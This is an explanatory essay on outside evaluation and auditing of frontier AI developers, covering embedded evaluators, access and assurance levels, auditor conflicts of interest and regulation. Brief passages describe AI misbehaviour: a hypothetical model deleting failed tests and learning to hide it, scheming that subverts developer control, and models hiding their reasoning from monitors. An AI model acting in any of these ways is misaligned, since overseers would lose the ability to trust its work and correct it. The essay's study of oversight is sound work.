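Outside reviewers would still miss some risks if they had more time with the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This seems right, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack, so outsiders would have had no final version to test. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the company's monitoring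 and its response to warnings, which testers can't learn much about by questioning a model.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs. They would look at saved versions of the model from different stages, the tasks and rewards that shaped it, and what staff did about warning signs. Suppose that halfway through training, a model starts deleting tests that its code has failed. Staff penalise this, and they stop seeing it. The final version may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to hide it. Comparing the versions from before and after the penalty might not settle which, but it would give reviewers far more evidence than the final version alone.

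### Freedom to publish

The public can remain misinformed even when a reviewer's findings are correct. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents.

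OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The evaluators assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

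Much of the secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of a monitor's weakness could help someone exploit it. But outsiders can't judge how serious the findings were or whether the fixes work. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The timing of publication also matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, because attackers could exploit it if it were published before engineers fixed it. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is that the company's safety argument is weak, because the model might be in public use before anyone outside reads the criticism.

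### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A company that can choose its reviewer has some control over the result, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 20% chance of approving a flawed risk assessment. A company that tries them in turn and publishes only an approval has a 49% chance of getting one.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

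In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit itself. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and in late 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million. The fees gave Andersen a strong reason to go easy on Enron, though they don't prove that it did. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

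Evaluators can guard against some conflicts of interest themselves. Apollo Research, for instance, does not let anyone with a financial interest in a company work on evaluations of it. This deals with staff who own shares, but an evaluation organisation may still need the company's cooperation for its next project.

### Enough people to read the evidence

An evaluator has to examine everything an agent did, because the agent may have reached the right answer through a forbidden shortcut. This work is expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits to evaluate on ExploitBench, not counting engineers' time.

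A small team has to sample the records or have AI agents read them, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Either way, the team can miss important failures. Hiring additional generalists wouldn't always help, because reviewing biological risk, security and company governance requires quite different experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

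### How much access, and how much confidence?

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, but doesn't specify what these mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| Level | What evaluators get | Standard in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
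|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

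"Information" here includes training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. The match with the code is the researchers' interpretation, and they expect the standards may change.

Shared levels would make evaluations easier to compare. But choosing a level requires an estimate of the model's risk, which the evaluation is supposed to help establish. If a developer wrongly thinks an update is minor, it will give outsiders AL1 access, which leaves them poorly placed to discover the mistake.

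Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how much confidence an audit of a company deserves. An evaluator with white-box access to a model may still rely on the company's word that customers get the same model, or that staff read the monitoring alerts. Auditors at higher levels rely less on such assurances.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on what companies tell the auditors, and a broader look at the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so an AAL-2 audit would still depend partly on the company's honesty.

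Brundage and colleagues also think an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. One assumption could be how much the system is used, but the auditor would then need usage figures from the company to know when the finding had lapsed.

### The move to embedded evaluators

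On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators with lasting access close to an employee's, during training and internal use as well as before release. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

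Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its first signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some of the others run evaluation organisations that stood to gain work from the pledges, though the conditions would also restrict them. The signatories wanted evaluators to have unfiltered communication with a company's board, as well as protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings were unflattering.

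OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training.

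Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes limits on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. The table compares the Forum's conditions with the terms that Boise State Public Radio, Mowshowitz and OpenAI describe.

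| The Forum's condition | OpenAI's terms in November |
|---|---|
| The same access as senior employees doing similar risk assessments | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records, but no Slack |
| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Apollo can talk to approved staff and ask OpenAI for access to others |
| Public findings, with time-limited redactions for a few specified reasons | Apollo can publish and explain the effect of redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
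| Several expert organisations covering different risks | Four organisations |
| No other significant business with the company | Assessors disclose conflicts, with cooling-off periods |

Apollo's publication terms are better than the summer pilot's. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If an employee mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, and Apollo couldn't find the records, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the employee had said.

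These terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A first phase can reasonably be narrower than the final arrangement, and METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect model release decisions.

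OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety, which led people to question its commitment to embedded evaluation. One had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. These accounts don't establish whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now tell assessors less about what goes wrong.

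### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo's assessment follows a design that it had published in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). "Scheming" means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers didn't intend. Apollo focuses on attempts to subvert the developers' control, and will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
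3. Models have never attempted it during internal use.
4. Anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would detect it.

Evaluators can try to disprove a specific claim, which makes it more useful to them than the question of whether a model is "safe". One confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. Supporting it is much harder, because a random check would probably miss a few attempts scattered among a billion decisions.

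Apollo will therefore have to rely heavily on OpenAI's monitors to pick out suspicious cases. If models can hide their reasoning from those monitors, a lack of flagged cases is only weak evidence that internal use was safe. Evaluators could plant simulated attempts at subversion and count how many the monitors catch, although a real attempt might look different.

A list of claims can also leave out some risks. All four claims are about models working against their developers, so a perfect result wouldn't show how often a model helps a criminal or deletes a customer's files. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on training and internal use. These assessments could reveal dangers that no customer has encountered yet, but they aren't designed to predict how many failures customers will see as use grows.

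The findings must also reach someone who can act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on development decisions. If Apollo's four months began with OpenAI's announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. Apollo's final reports can't inform the release of any model before then, although OpenAI could act on earlier warnings.

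### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its classifiers learns how to get past its protections, and a leak could help attackers. Even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. People who work with several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and CNA reports that companies worry about this.

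Outside reviews also take staff time. Engineers have to set up secure access and explain their systems to assessors, and several assessors may ask for the same records. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries. Evaluators could read sensitive documents in a secure room, use accounts that expire, and work through one staff member who coordinates their requests. METR and Redwood's researchers already worked under similar rules during the summer pilot, with escorts and OpenAI devices that never left the building. Standard terms would save companies from negotiating every contract from scratch.

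Security gives a company good reason to control how assessors handle its secrets, but little reason to control what they conclude. An assessor can study training code on site and report that a monitor misses certain actions without publishing the code. Security also doesn't justify letting the company choose which employees assessors hear from, since the company could require confidentiality in every conversation.

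Evaluators, like developers, have confidential material to protect, including their test questions. If developers see these questions, they may end up in the training data, and later models may score well without being safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that arrangements should protect both sides' privacy. This could be difficult when evaluators must work on the developer's devices.

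Close access can also make evaluators less independent. People who spend months in a company's office come to depend on its staff for help, and may start to see borderline decisions as the company does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI and the assessors describe the work as "collaborations", and reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual team members. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Goodfire's role raises this concern most clearly, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

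More distance from developers would protect evaluators' independence but let them see less. It would be better for several organisations to examine the same important claim and publish their disagreements. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories wanted companies to encourage this. OpenAI's four assessors mostly work on different questions, so they will have fewer chances to catch one another's mistakes.

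### Which outside reviews are compulsory?

Developers still arrange most outside reviews voluntarily. In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November assessments as part of meeting these commitments. But the accord is voluntary, so an evaluator that gets too little access can't use it to force a company to give more.

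The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, though tied to a binding law, the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The code makes exceptions for a model similar in safety to one already assessed, and for a company that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions are practical while evaluators are scarce, but they mean a shortage of evaluators can leave a risky model without an outside test.

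Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, while California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. The registry could make auditors easier to find and compare, but it doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire one.

The EU code comes closest to covering deployment scale. It lists the number of users among the possible sources of risk companies should consider, but doesn't require outside evaluators to estimate how many failures to expect at a given level of use. The accord's promises, as NPR describes them, cover capabilities, behaviour and safety practices, but not the amount of use. Illinois's audits could cover growth in use, but an annual audit doesn't automatically include a forecast of failures, and a model's use could grow tenfold between audits.
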